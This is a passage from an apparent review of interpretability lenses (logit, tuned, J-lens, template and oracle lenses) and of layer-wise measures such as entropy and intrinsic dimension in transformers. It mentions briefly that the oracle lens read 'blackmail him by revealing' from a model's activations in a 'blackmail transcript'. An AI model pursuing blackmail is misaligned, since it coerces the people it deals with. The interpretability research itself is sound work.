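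*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had already found that the covariance of activations (how their coordinates vary together) differs more between layers that are further apart. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which summarises those results, adds that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens. How badly the logit lens fails depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies both lenses to models that run the same layers several times, with a prompt to think of a sport without naming it. In the middle layers of one model, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave fragments of punctuation. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens showed the right word weakly and the J-lens showed it clearly. These are single readings, chosen in the paper as characteristic of each model.

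The tuned lens fails for a different reason. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it predicts from early signals what kind of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that kind. For the protein sequence, it gave the next letter, and for the poem and the face, it gave whitespace. For the planet prompt, "Mars" appeared in some of its readings, but at lower ranks.

Their explanation means that "red" at L38 could be a lucky guess. If the activation at that depth represents only that the answer is a colour, "red" is a reasonable guess. A prompt whose answer is a rarer colour would help to distinguish a guess from an answer the model has already computed. Gurnee and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the two failures, so the examples don't show how common either failure is.

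### Directions that affect the output

A lens can find the right word without finding the direction the model computes with. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's component along each lens's vector for the intermediate step and measured the change in the model's output probabilities with KL divergence. On multihop prompts, ablating J-lens directions caused roughly twice the divergence of ablating logit-lens or tuned-lens directions.

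A large divergence shows that a direction affects the output, but not that it represents the intended concept. Swapping one intermediate for another is a stricter test, because the output has to change to one particular answer. Swaps along J-lens directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions in all three Claude models tested.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, seems to overstate the point when it claims that the logit lens and the tuned lens are largely useless for intervention. An effect about half as large is still an effect, and Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which Li et al. redirected a model's answers by patching along directions decoded with the logit lens.

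### Does the test favour the J-lens?

The ranking reverses when the target is the model's own next-token prediction. The tuned lens matches that prediction best at every depth, as expected, since it is trained to do so. The J-lens matches it worst, and through most of the network its KL divergence from the model's output is higher than even the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, because the directions that best predict the output are not those that best reveal the computation that produces it.

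The six-family test puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to trace how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer, but the test excludes any intermediate that matches the prediction, so a tuned lens that worked perfectly would often fail. The poetry family particularly suits the J-lens because the model produces a planned rhyme several tokens later, and only the J-lens takes later positions into account.

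The logit lens is the fairer comparison because no training biases it towards the answer. It trails the J-lens in every family, though only slightly in two. Gurnee and colleagues also compared versions of the J-lens on this test, so a little of its lead may come from fitting the method to the test, although the versions differed little.

The tuned lens remains a reasonable choice for questions about predictions, and sometimes the choice of lens hardly matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in an exploratory check on 100 prompts and found no sign that this significantly affected the results.

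A lens that predicts tokens better is not always worse at showing concepts. Yan and colleagues tried to separate the J-lens's ability to predict nearby tokens from its ability to show concepts at a few influential positions. They built versions that used only the Jacobians from each position to itself, and versions that left those Jacobians out. The two abilities tended to improve or worsen together. The trade-off between the tuned lens and the J-lens may therefore have more to do with how each lens is fitted than with a general conflict between the two tasks.

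### Where the lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another on ordinary text. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between two lenses' vectors for the same token, averaged over the vocabulary. They also measured how often the lenses gave the same top token and how far their probabilities diverged. The results differ across four depth ranges:

| Depth | Lens vectors | Readings |
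|---|---|---|
| L0–33 | Logit and tuned lenses have a similarity of about 0.9; J-lens vectors are nearly perpendicular to both | No pair agrees |
| About L38–58 | Similarity between J-lens and logit lens climbs from near 0 to about 0.7 | J-lens and logit lens still rarely agree |
| About L62–92 | All three continue towards the same directions | J-lens and logit lens converge; the tuned lens remains an outlier |
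| Last few layers | Similarities approach 1 | All three show the next token |

The two lenses in the first row have almost the same vectors but give different readings because the tuned lens adds a constant, $b_\ell$, which the cosine similarity ignores. When Gurnee and colleagues removed this constant, the divergence between the two lenses fell to nearly zero. The tuned lens's matrix therefore had almost no effect in these layers, and the lens's entire advantage at prediction came from the constant.

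Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens's output doesn't depend on its input at these depths. That would be true if the constant is much larger than the activation. If it isn't, the tuned lens combines the logit lens's output with a fixed bias, probably toward common words. In either case, its improvement over the logit lens doesn't come from anything the model has computed about the text.

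The disagreement alone can't show which lens is right in the second range. The recovery test helps here because these are the layers where Gurnee and colleagues most often found concepts with the J-lens that they missed with the logit lens.

### Fragments and unreadable words

The recovery test uses only concepts that fit into one token, and many don't. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", which appears in J-lens readings as "prompt" and "injection", so the reader has to combine them. A fragment can also belong to several concepts. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, note that "black" could begin "black hole" or "black coffee". Averaging the vectors of a phrase's tokens doesn't solve the problem, because "black hole" and "hole black" would then have the same vector.

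*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, uses a workaround for names. It ranks the first token of each content word in a name and keeps the best rank, discarding any token shared by two of the candidates being compared. This works for checking a known list of names but doesn't help someone who has no idea what the activation represents.

Some of the J-lens's top tokens make no sense to a human reader, even in the middle band. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. They haven't measured how often this happens. Even a clear reading is only a list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any indication of how the model relates them.

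### The template lens

The template lens covers longer words by building each word's vector from passages that stop just before the word would appear. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write these passages for about 12,700 common words, without using the word itself. The vector for word $w$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$t_w(\ell) = (\Sigma_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}\big(\mu_w(\ell) - \mu(\ell)\big)$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average activation at the end of the passages for $w$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of activations over the whole set. The small constant $\lambda$ stabilizes the inverse. The resulting vector is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to output $w$ from other contexts, after allowing for how activations normally vary.

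Stein's lemma, the identity that links average slopes to regression, also links this vector to the J-lens. Let $x$ be an activation and $g(x)$ the probability that the next word is $w$. The average slope of $g$ is close to what the J-lens measures, and for Gaussian activations it equals $\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]$. Because the expectation weights each activation by how likely $w$ is to come next, it equals $P(w)(\mu_w - \mu)$, where $P(w)$ is the overall probability of $w$. Apart from $\lambda$, the average slope is the template vector multiplied by $P(w)$, so the two have the same direction.

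For real models the match is only approximate, for the same reasons that the match between the J-lens and regression is approximate. In addition, the J-lens measures slopes of the final activation, whereas this argument uses slopes of the next word's probability.

Gurnee and colleagues tested both lenses on 126 multihop prompts whose intermediates were one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on single-token intermediates but got sharply worse as they grew longer, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. When the intermediate was "photosynthesis", for example, the J-lens recovered only "phot", but the template lens ranked the whole word first. On single-token intermediates, the J-lens was slightly better in this set, and the template lens was modestly better on the 50 multihop prompts from the main study.

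The template lens also has faults. It tends to skip to the answer, which isn't surprising because, like the tuned lens, it fits a linear predictor to what the model will output. A few words also appear near the top of its readings in many texts where they seem irrelevant, and Gurnee and colleagues filter them out. At the final layer, the lens's top ten words included the model's next word only 67% of the time, even when counting only cases where that word was in the lens's vocabulary. Researchers must also choose that vocabulary in advance, and each word requires a few hundred runs of the model, so the full list of 12,700 words takes millions of runs.

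### From words to phrases

The oracle lens trains two additional models because listing every useful phrase in advance would be impractical. The reconstructor learns from template vectors to turn any phrase into a vector. The oracle takes an activation as input and proposes phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a non-negative sum of the phrases' vectors comes close to the original activation. The reconstructor stays fixed during this stage so that it can't adapt to the oracle's phrases.

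Gurnee and colleagues built an oracle lens for Claude Haiku 4.5. They rescaled the activations so that every direction varied equally, and the lens's phrases then explained an average of 31% of the variance on held-out transcripts. Because of the rescaling, this figure can't be compared directly with the J-space's share of at most 10%.

Some of the oracle lens's phrases are much more specific than J-lens readings. In the blackmail transcript, where the J-lens showed "black", the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing". On buggy code, it gave "delete keys while iterating", which describes the error. At most positions its phrases resemble upcoming text, but at full stops, newlines and other boundaries they often read like comments on the situation. These comments didn't appear in continuations sampled from the model at the same boundaries, which suggests that they don't simply predict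 what the model would write next.

The published examples were selected, and two of them show the best of five attempts. Gurnee and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that the fixed reconstructor makes invented content less likely than in comparable methods. The oracle lens also learns from template vectors, so it may inherit their tendency to skip to the answer. It takes substantially more compute than the other lenses because it requires training two models.

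Gong and colleagues offer a cheaper method, which they call Concept Lens. Take a prompt whose answer is "event horizon", for which the model should first think of a black hole. In Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth at layer 24. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Show the model the original prompt along with "black", and let it complete the phrase. This produces candidates such as "black hole".
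2. Put each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember it and then gives an unrelated fact about Paris. A weighted average of the activations during that fact, minus their usual values, becomes the candidate's vector.
3. Find the vector at the original layer that has the same effect through the J-lens, as nearly as possible. Rank the candidates alongside ordinary tokens by how well they match the original activation.

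Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts with each of five open models. The correct concept reached the top ten on 36.6% of prompts, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Starting from a different token-level lens, the R-lens, raised the figure to 54.5%. Most failures occurred because the first step never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added that phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten on 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the setup.

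The first step also makes the results harder to interpret, because the model is given the whole prompt again and can generate "black hole" from it even if the original activation represented something vaguer. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases. The final ranking reduces this problem somewhat, because it doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose each candidate.

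Gong and colleagues checked the candidate vectors by splitting single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vectors identified the original word among 500 in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for vectors built directly from the fragments. This is good evidence that the vectors represent the intended concepts, but it doesn't show that those concepts were present in the activation being read.

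One of their examples depends on that difference. They gave a model two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, but for the contradictory puzzle Concept Lens showed "contradiction between the statements". The model could have detected the contradiction while proposing candidates, so only the final ranking is evidence that the model had detected it earlier.

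## Where do lens readings place the start and end of the middle band?

A lens gives a list of words at every layer, even where the list is mostly noise. To find the range in which J-lens readings are worth interpreting, Gurnee and colleagues looked for depths at which the lens's vectors and readings change. Anyone with access to a model's weights can apply the same procedure:

1. Fit a J-lens at evenly spaced layers, from the first to the last.
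2. Compare the J-lens vectors of every pair of layers using centered kernel alignment, and look for blocks of similar layers.
3. Run the model on ordinary text and plot three statistics of the readings by depth: how often they match the model's next-token prediction, how strongly they favour a few tokens, and how long the top token persists across positions.
4. Plot the effective dimensionality of the J-lens vectors at each layer.
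5. Place the start of the band where these measures first change together, and the end where the readings turn into next-token predictions.
6. Check the start with a measurement that doesn't use the lens.

### Blocks of similar layers

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two layers are by comparing the relationships between tokens within each layer. If "spider" is close to "insect" and far from "Tuesday" at both layers, and other tokens also keep similar relative distances, the two layers get a high score. Comparing the vectors for "spider" directly could be misleading, because a model may rotate its representations from one layer to the next.

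Let $V_\ell = W_U J_\ell$ be the matrix of J-lens vectors at layer $\ell$, with one row for each of $n$ tokens. The product $K_\ell = V_\ell V_\ell^\top$ then contains the inner product of every pair of tokens. In its usual linear form, CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(\ell, m) = \frac{\text{tr}(K_\ell H K_m H)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(K_\ell H K_\ell H)\;\text{tr}(K_m H K_m H)}}$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts averages. The score is 1 if the two centred sets of inner products are proportional, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating all the vectors at one layer leaves $K_\ell$ unchanged, so it doesn't affect the score.

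Computed directly, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require 10 billion inner products per layer. But the numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of $J_\ell^\top C J_m$, where $C = W_U^\top H W_U$, and this matrix is only as wide as an activation. The terms in the denominator simplify in the same way. The formula then contains only the unembedding and the lens matrices, so this step needs no text beyond what the lens was fitted on.

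For Sonnet 4.5, the scores show three blocks of layers. The first covers about the first third of the depth, the second is much longer, and the third is a short block just before the output. The vectors at the last layer must encode next-token predictions, and those at the first layer can't mean much, because an activation there represents only the current token. Gurnee and colleagues infer that if J-lens vectors act as a workspace anywhere, they do so in the middle block. This is an argument by elimination, so it doesn't yet show that the middle block does anything special.

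They also report that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models, that some blocks contain smaller ones, and that plotting only a sample of layers makes the changes look sharper than they are. Rotating a layer's coordinates doesn't change CKA, but the stretches that Murphy and Brostow describe do, so part of a block's edge could come from a stretch that doesn't affect what the model does.

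### Four statistics by depth

Next-token accuracy is the fraction of positions at which the model's most probable next token is among the lens's top $k$ tokens. It must be high at the final layer, where the model produces its prediction. It should be lower in layers where the readings mostly show intermediate conclusions, such as "spider" in the spider prompt, which is not the next word. A steep rise across layers suggests that the readings have shifted from intermediate conclusions to upcoming words.

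Excess kurtosis measures how strongly a reading favours a few tokens. For a single reading with scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ before the softmax and mean score $\bar z$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2\right)^2} - 3$$

A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of 0, which is roughly what we would expect if an activation had no particular relation to any token's vector. Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean, so a few very high scores raise it quickly. If 100,000 scores follow a bell curve except for ten that lie 10 standard deviations above the mean, the excess kurtosis is about 0.9. If those ten lie 20 standard deviations above the mean, it is about 15. A rise from zero therefore suggests that the lens has begun to pick out particular words.

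The third statistic is the autocorrelation of the top token. Gurnee and colleagues measure how often the top token is the same at positions $t$ and $t + \Delta$. The score is the logarithm of this rate minus the logarithm of the rate after shuffling the positions. If the tokens match 4% of the time, and 1% of the time after shuffling, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A faulty lens that always gave the same token would score zero, because its readings would match 100% of the time both before and after shuffling. Representations of individual words should change at every position, while those of a topic or task should persist, so the score should be highest in layers that hold abstract content.

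Effective dimensionality describes the J-lens vectors themselves. If $\lambda_i$ is their variance along the $i$-th most important direction and $d$ is the number of coordinates in an activation, the statistic is

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\min\Big\{r : \sum_{i \le r} \lambda_i \ge p \sum_{i} \lambda_i\Big\}$$

where $p$ is a chosen share of the variance. With $p = 0.9$, a value of 0.05 would mean that 5% of the dimensions capture 90% of the variance. When the value is low, tens of thousands of tokens share a few directions and the lens can hardly tell them apart. In the extreme case where every J-lens vector lay on one line, each reading would rank the vocabulary in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. A lens can only give specific readings once its vectors have spread out.

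In Sonnet 4.5, the four statistics changed as follows:

| Statistic | First third of the layers | Start of the band | Within the band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Small rise | Slow rise | Steep rise |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | Begins to rise | Raised | Falls |
| Persistence of the top token | Near the shuffled level | Sharp rise | Highest | Falls back towards the shuffled level |
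| Effective dimensionality | Small | Sharp rise | Vectors span most of the residual stream | Second, smaller rise |

None of these would be convincing alone. A reading can have high kurtosis because it strongly favours a meaningless fragment, and a token can persist because of the text's formatting. The fall in kurtosis near the output doesn't mean that the model has become less certain, because a prediction can be confident without extreme scores. The softmax turns a 5-point lead in score into odds of about 150 to 1.

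Some of the change in the last layers would appear in any transformer, because the J-lens nearly becomes the logit lens close to its target layer. Next-token accuracy and dimensionality must therefore approach their final values, so the informative measurement is the depth at which they start to do so.

### From L38 to L92

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the band runs from about L38 to about L92. They sampled 25 layers, with none between L33 and L38 or between L92 and L96. Even if the changes at both ends were perfectly sharp, the band could start anywhere in the first gap and end anywhere in the second. In a model with 96 layers, each gap would be about four layers wide.

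The end is less certain than this spacing suggests. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of endpoint "somewhat post-hoc" and say they have no principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from one that drives the next word. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in readings from within the band, and next-token accuracy rises slowly throughout it. Removing a concept's J-lens vector in L75–92 also makes the model less likely to name that concept, much as one would expect in output layers. L92 is therefore best read as the depth beyond which next-token predictions dominate, though they begin to appear well before it.

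The invited review agrees that models have a space for storing intermediate results, but questions some of the finer details of Gurnee and colleagues' analysis of its structure, because some of the evidence may have other explanations or may not generalise between models. Gurnee and colleagues also report that intermediate results in an arithmetic problem appear at separate, successive depths. The review describes the order as persuasive but notes that neighbouring points on the graph are probably several layers apart, so the divisions may be less sharp than they look.

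### How much the band holds at once

The number of J-lens vectors active at once, which Gurnee and colleagues call occupancy, also changes at the start of the band. It is near zero through the first third of the layers, then rises to a plateau at its median of about 25. Even on this plateau, the J-space explains at most 10% more of the variation in activations than an equally large random set does, so most of what an activation represents lies outside the J-space.

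Gurnee and colleagues measured capacity in concepts instead of vectors by giving the model lists of 80 comma-separated words and reading the lens at each comma. They counted a listed word as present if it ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens at any layer in the band.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma. This number stayed flat as the list grew because older words dropped out as new ones arrived. In the readings from L79 alone, only one or two were present. The count is higher when layers are pooled because different layers hold different words, which Gurnee and colleagues suggest is one way the model increases its capacity.

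Lists of related words gave a very different result. After the single word "shark", the readings already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Within the first few items of a list from one category, the readings included nearly all 80 of its words, even those the model had not yet processed. Those later words cannot be a memory of the list, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category by using the vectors of many of its members together.

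This result depends partly on the counting rule. Each reading lists only 25 tokens, so a count of nearly 80 words must combine readings from at least three layers. J-lens vectors for related words also tend to be similar, so one general "animal" direction in an activation could raise the scores of dozens of animals. The top 25 tokens alone don't show whether the activation contains one such direction or represents 25 animals separately.

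The readings change quickly when the category does. After eight animals followed by a single colour, colour words dominated and most of the animals had disappeared. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Words could stay in the readings long after they appeared in the text if the category didn't change, so new content does much more to clear old words than distance does.

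Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare these figures with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. They argue that the lens may inflate the figure of 25 because it describes everything in output tokens, and several tokens can refer to different aspects of the same object or scene. They use list experiments by Gurnee and colleagues to reach a lower estimate of typically one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. They suggest that these ideas together may be best understood as a single "state of mind" or context.

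The estimate of "about six" comes from lens readings at the commas in lists of unrelated nouns, so it may not apply to other tasks. It also describes a single token position. Attention heads can still fetch a word from an earlier position after it has dropped out of the current reading, which people can't do with a word they have forgotten.

Another experiment suggests that computing something leaves less room for other content at the same position than holding a concept does. The model copied a sentence while concentrating on two things unrelated to it. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, they appeared together about as often as chance would predict. At positions where one was in the top ten tokens, the other was too 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that took the second measurement from a different prompt. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work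 out 3² − 2, the two shared a position only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. The answer, seven, reached the top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task.

### Does the lens fail in the early layers?

Every measure so far uses the J-lens. The kernel-alignment blocks and the effective dimensionality come from its matrices, and the occupancy, the word counts and the other statistics come from its readings. If the lens failed in the first third of the model, its readings there would be noise. The scores would resemble a bell curve, the top token would neither match the next word nor persist, and few vectors would count as active. One would expect the same results if the early layers held nothing the model could put into words. The agreement between the measures therefore adds little to the case for an early boundary,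 because a single faulty lens could produce all of these results.

There are good reasons to suspect the lens. Its single matrix replaces the most computation in the earliest layers, where Yan and colleagues found larger approximation errors in Qwen3-8B. Averaging across texts could also lose information. If an early representation of "spider" affects the output by a different route in each text, its slopes will point in different directions and partly cancel. The average would then keep only the few directions that most texts share, which could explain why the early vectors have such low dimensionality.

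Early layers may also contain little that can be put into words, because attention heads must first combine information from several words and low-level processing of the text may take up some layers. The early block in the kernel alignment is compatible with either explanation. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open and say that parts of the model's "true workspace" may operate in earlier layers, where the lens can't detect them.

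### Blending two countries

To check the start of the band without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model artificially ambiguous words. They took a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors (embeddings) of two countries:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

Suppose $B$ is Japan and $A$ is Norway. Then $\alpha = 0$ gives pure Japan, $\alpha = 1$ gives pure Norway, and $\alpha = 0.6$ gives a blend that is 60% Norway. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in each, and recorded the activation at the blended word at every layer.

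The projection share measures how far an activation lies along the line from the pure-Japan activation to the pure-Norway activation at the same layer:

$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha) - h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1) - h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1) - h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}$$

The share is 0 for pure Japan and 1 for pure Norway, by definition. Before the first layer, the activation is a linear blend of the two, so the share equals $\alpha$. Any later difference between the share and $\alpha$ must come from the model's layers. For example, if a layer produces nearly the same output for a 60% Norway blend as for pure Norway, the share at $\alpha = 0.6$ will be close to 1.

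In the early layers, the share was roughly proportional to $\alpha$. From about L38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched between them at a threshold value of $\alpha$. The threshold differed from trial to trial, so Gurnee and colleagues aligned the trials on it before combining them. Without this step, sharp switches at different values of $\alpha$ would have averaged into a gentle slope.

The sharpening was gradual. It can be measured by how much $\alpha$ has to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. This width is 0.8 if the share simply equals $\alpha$. The width fell steeply between about L21 and L42, so L38 lies towards the end of the change. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the width separately for the activation's component along the two countries' J-lens vectors and for what remained after they removed the 16 strongest J-lens vectors. The width fell for both, but the J-lens component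 was consistently somewhat sharper and reached its minimum width earlier.

They then chose the most ambiguous blend for each pair of countries and looked at individual trials. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the model, most trials had settled near 0 or 1 in the J-space component, while many were still near 0.5 in the remainder. By the middle of the band, the trials had split into two groups in both components. The same blend in the same sentence produces essentially the same activation every time, so the differences between trials must come from the countries and sentences. In the brain, by contrast, an identical stimulus at the threshold of awareness can produce different responses on different occasions.

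The experiment makes it hard to attribute the early boundary to the lens alone. The whole activation's response to ambiguous words changes at about the depth where the lens output becomes readable, and the projection share uses neither the J-lens nor the vocabulary. Janiak et al., whom Gurnee and colleagues cite, also found sharp boundaries between stable regions when they interpolated between inputs.

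But the experiment measures when the model settles on one interpretation of a word, not when content becomes available to put into words. The early layers contain information about both countries, since the projection share follows the blend. When the input was a single country, its name began to appear in J-lens readings after a few layers, well before L38. By L38, one of the two names appeared even for the most ambiguous blends. The lens can therefore read some content in the first third of the model, but detecting a word the model has just read is much easier than detecting a conclusion it has worked out. Early layers could still hold such conclusions in a form that the lens misses.

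Country names are also a narrow test. Blended embeddings never occur in ordinary text, so the model may be correcting a strange input towards the nearest familiar word instead of choosing between two interpretations. The results don't show where the band ends, because the switch stays about equally sharp from L38 onwards.

Dehaene and Naccache had asked for an experiment of this kind because, in their theory, ignition requires content to enter the workspace in an all-or-nothing way. They accept that the J-space quickly moves to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. They also find its high kurtosis intriguing, because they would expect such spiky activity from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. But they still say ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They propose showing the same picture at increasing contrast to a model that accepts images. If ignition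 occurs, J-space representations should switch on at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily with contrast.

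## Do measures that ignore the vocabulary pick out the same layers?

The blended-country experiment found a change at about L38 without using the lens, but it tested only one narrow kind of input. Several groups have looked for changes across the layers of open models using methods that don't involve a vocabulary. They measure how activations are arranged, the statistics of attention heads, or the damage from removing a layer. If these methods identify the same layers as the J-lens, the middle band is less likely to be an artefact of the lens.

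### How widely activations spread

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measure the spread of activations with matrix-based entropy. They put the activations of all the tokens in a prompt into a matrix $Z$, with one row per token. The eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$ show how much of the activations' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the entropy is

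$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If every token's activation points in the same direction, one share is 1 and the entropy is 0. Four activations of equal length at right angles to each other have four shares of 1/4, so the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39.

In Pythia, a family of open models, the entropy fell in the middle layers and then rose again, with a deeper dip in larger models. The dip was largely absent from BERT, which reads text in both directions, and from Mamba, which isn't a transformer. An image model that predicts one patch after another also showed the dip. Skean and colleagues therefore attribute it to training a model to predict what comes next, in language or in images.

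They interpret it as a bottleneck in which the model discards irrelevant detail. In support, they report that activations from the best intermediate layer beat those from the final layer by 2% to 16% on average across 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across most layers of Llama 3 8B. These results don't establish that low entropy is a sign of pooling, although activations might become more alike as each takes in information from the others.

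### One token can produce the dip

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler explanation. Many language models develop a very large activation at the first token of the text, which is often a special marker with no content. The length of this activation vector can grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Many attention heads then direct most of their attention to this token, called an "attention sink".

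Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $c = M/R$. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest share satisfies

$$p_1 \ge \frac{c}{c+1}$$

Their full bound also accounts for other activations that point partly in the same direction, and these only raise the bound. As $c$ grows, $p_1$ approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0.

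If 100 tokens have activations of length 1 that are all at right angles to each other, the entropy is log 100, or about 4.6. Multiplying the first activation by 1,000 lowers the entropy to about 0.0015, even though the other 99 activations are unchanged and no information has moved between tokens.

Real models come close to this extreme. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the entropy nearly equalled the theorem's upper bound. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the output of the first layer's MLP block at the first token in Llama 3 8B, that token's activation stayed within twice the length of the others, and the normalised entropy remained at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the large activation in several stages, and the dip in entropy disappeared only when the researchers blocked every stage.

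Skean and colleagues found that entropy drops markedly in the residual stream, while the outputs of attention and MLP blocks are only mildly compressed before the model adds them to the stream. They suggest that the addition filters out noise. But one huge vector that stays in the stream while later layers add vectors of ordinary size would also produce this difference.

Low entropy is therefore poor evidence of pooling. In fact, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that most mixing between tokens happens before the dip. They divide the model into three phases:

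- **Mixing, up to about L20.** Heads spread their attention broadly over earlier tokens.
- **Compression, about L20–85.** Many heads attend mainly to the first token, from which they retrieve almost nothing.
- **Refinement, about L85–100.** Token activations become more similar in length, and heads attend to particular positions, often the current token or the one before it.

If this is right, the layers with the lowest entropy are those where tokens exchange the least information. Those layers could still pool information, because MLP blocks can combine what earlier heads have brought to a position. The strength of the sinks also varies with the prompt, so some heads may become active only for texts that require them. The score used to measure mixing is low for any head that attends to a single token, so it can't distinguish a head that retrieves nothing from one that retrieves the right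 word. The evidence for reduced mixing therefore comes from the separate measure of attention to the first token.

Middle layers perform well whether or not the entropy argument holds. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations from every layer and got the best results at L25–75. They think compression helps, but the large first activation doesn't by itself simplify the others. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026), which studies the DNA model Evo, recommends taking activations from layer 10, just before compression begins at layer 11. In language models, it would be useful to recompute the entropy without the first token and see whether any dip remains.

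### How many dimensions the texts occupy

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite result, with dimensionality rising in intermediate layers. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a point within a set. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though it occupies three-dimensional space.

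The estimate uses distances between neighbouring points. In a set with intrinsic dimension $d$, the number of points within a small distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance to a point's $k$-th nearest neighbour, doubling the number of neighbours therefore gives

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

The ratio is 2 on a line, about 1.41 on a sheet and about 1.07 in ten dimensions. Cheng and colleagues fit $d$ to these ratios over many points, typically with $k$ around 32. Each point was the activation at the last token of a 20-token text, and they used 10,000 texts at a time.

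Cheng and colleagues tested five models with 32 layers each. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, or about L19–63. In OPT 6.7B it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23, or L53–72. These boundaries depend on the convention that the phase ends where the curve of estimated dimension, after its peak, changes from bending downwards to bending upwards. Even at the peak, the estimated dimension was on the order of ten, compared with 4,096 coordinates per activation.

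Shuffling the words of the texts removed the peak, and untrained models had none. The accuracy of small classifiers trained on each layer also changed at about the same depth. Classifiers that had to recover the length of a sentence or detect particular words got worse as the peak began. Those that had to detect swapped words or an out-of-place noun or verb reached nearly their best accuracy within the peak and generally stayed there afterwards. This is good evidence that the activations represent grammar and meaning by then, but it doesn't show that many later components use that information.

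Entropy can dip where intrinsic dimension peaks because the two measures compare different tokens. Skean and colleagues compare all the tokens within a prompt, including the first. Cheng and colleagues compare the last tokens of different prompts, so the first token's huge activation isn't among their points. Whether intrinsic dimension rises or falls can also depend on the procedure. Cheng and colleagues note that Valeriani et al., who averaged over tokens in vision and protein models, found meaningful content in a low-dimensional valley. They suggest the different methods may partly explain the different results.

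### Information that needs two sources

Information theory offers a more direct way to test whether information from different sources has been combined, which neither entropy nor intrinsic dimension measures. If a target is the XOR of two random bits, it is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. One bit alone gives no information about the target, but both together determine it, so the information is called synergistic. If each bit is instead a copy of the target, either one is enough to determine it, and the information is called redundant.

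Partial information decomposition splits what two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ reveal about a target $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

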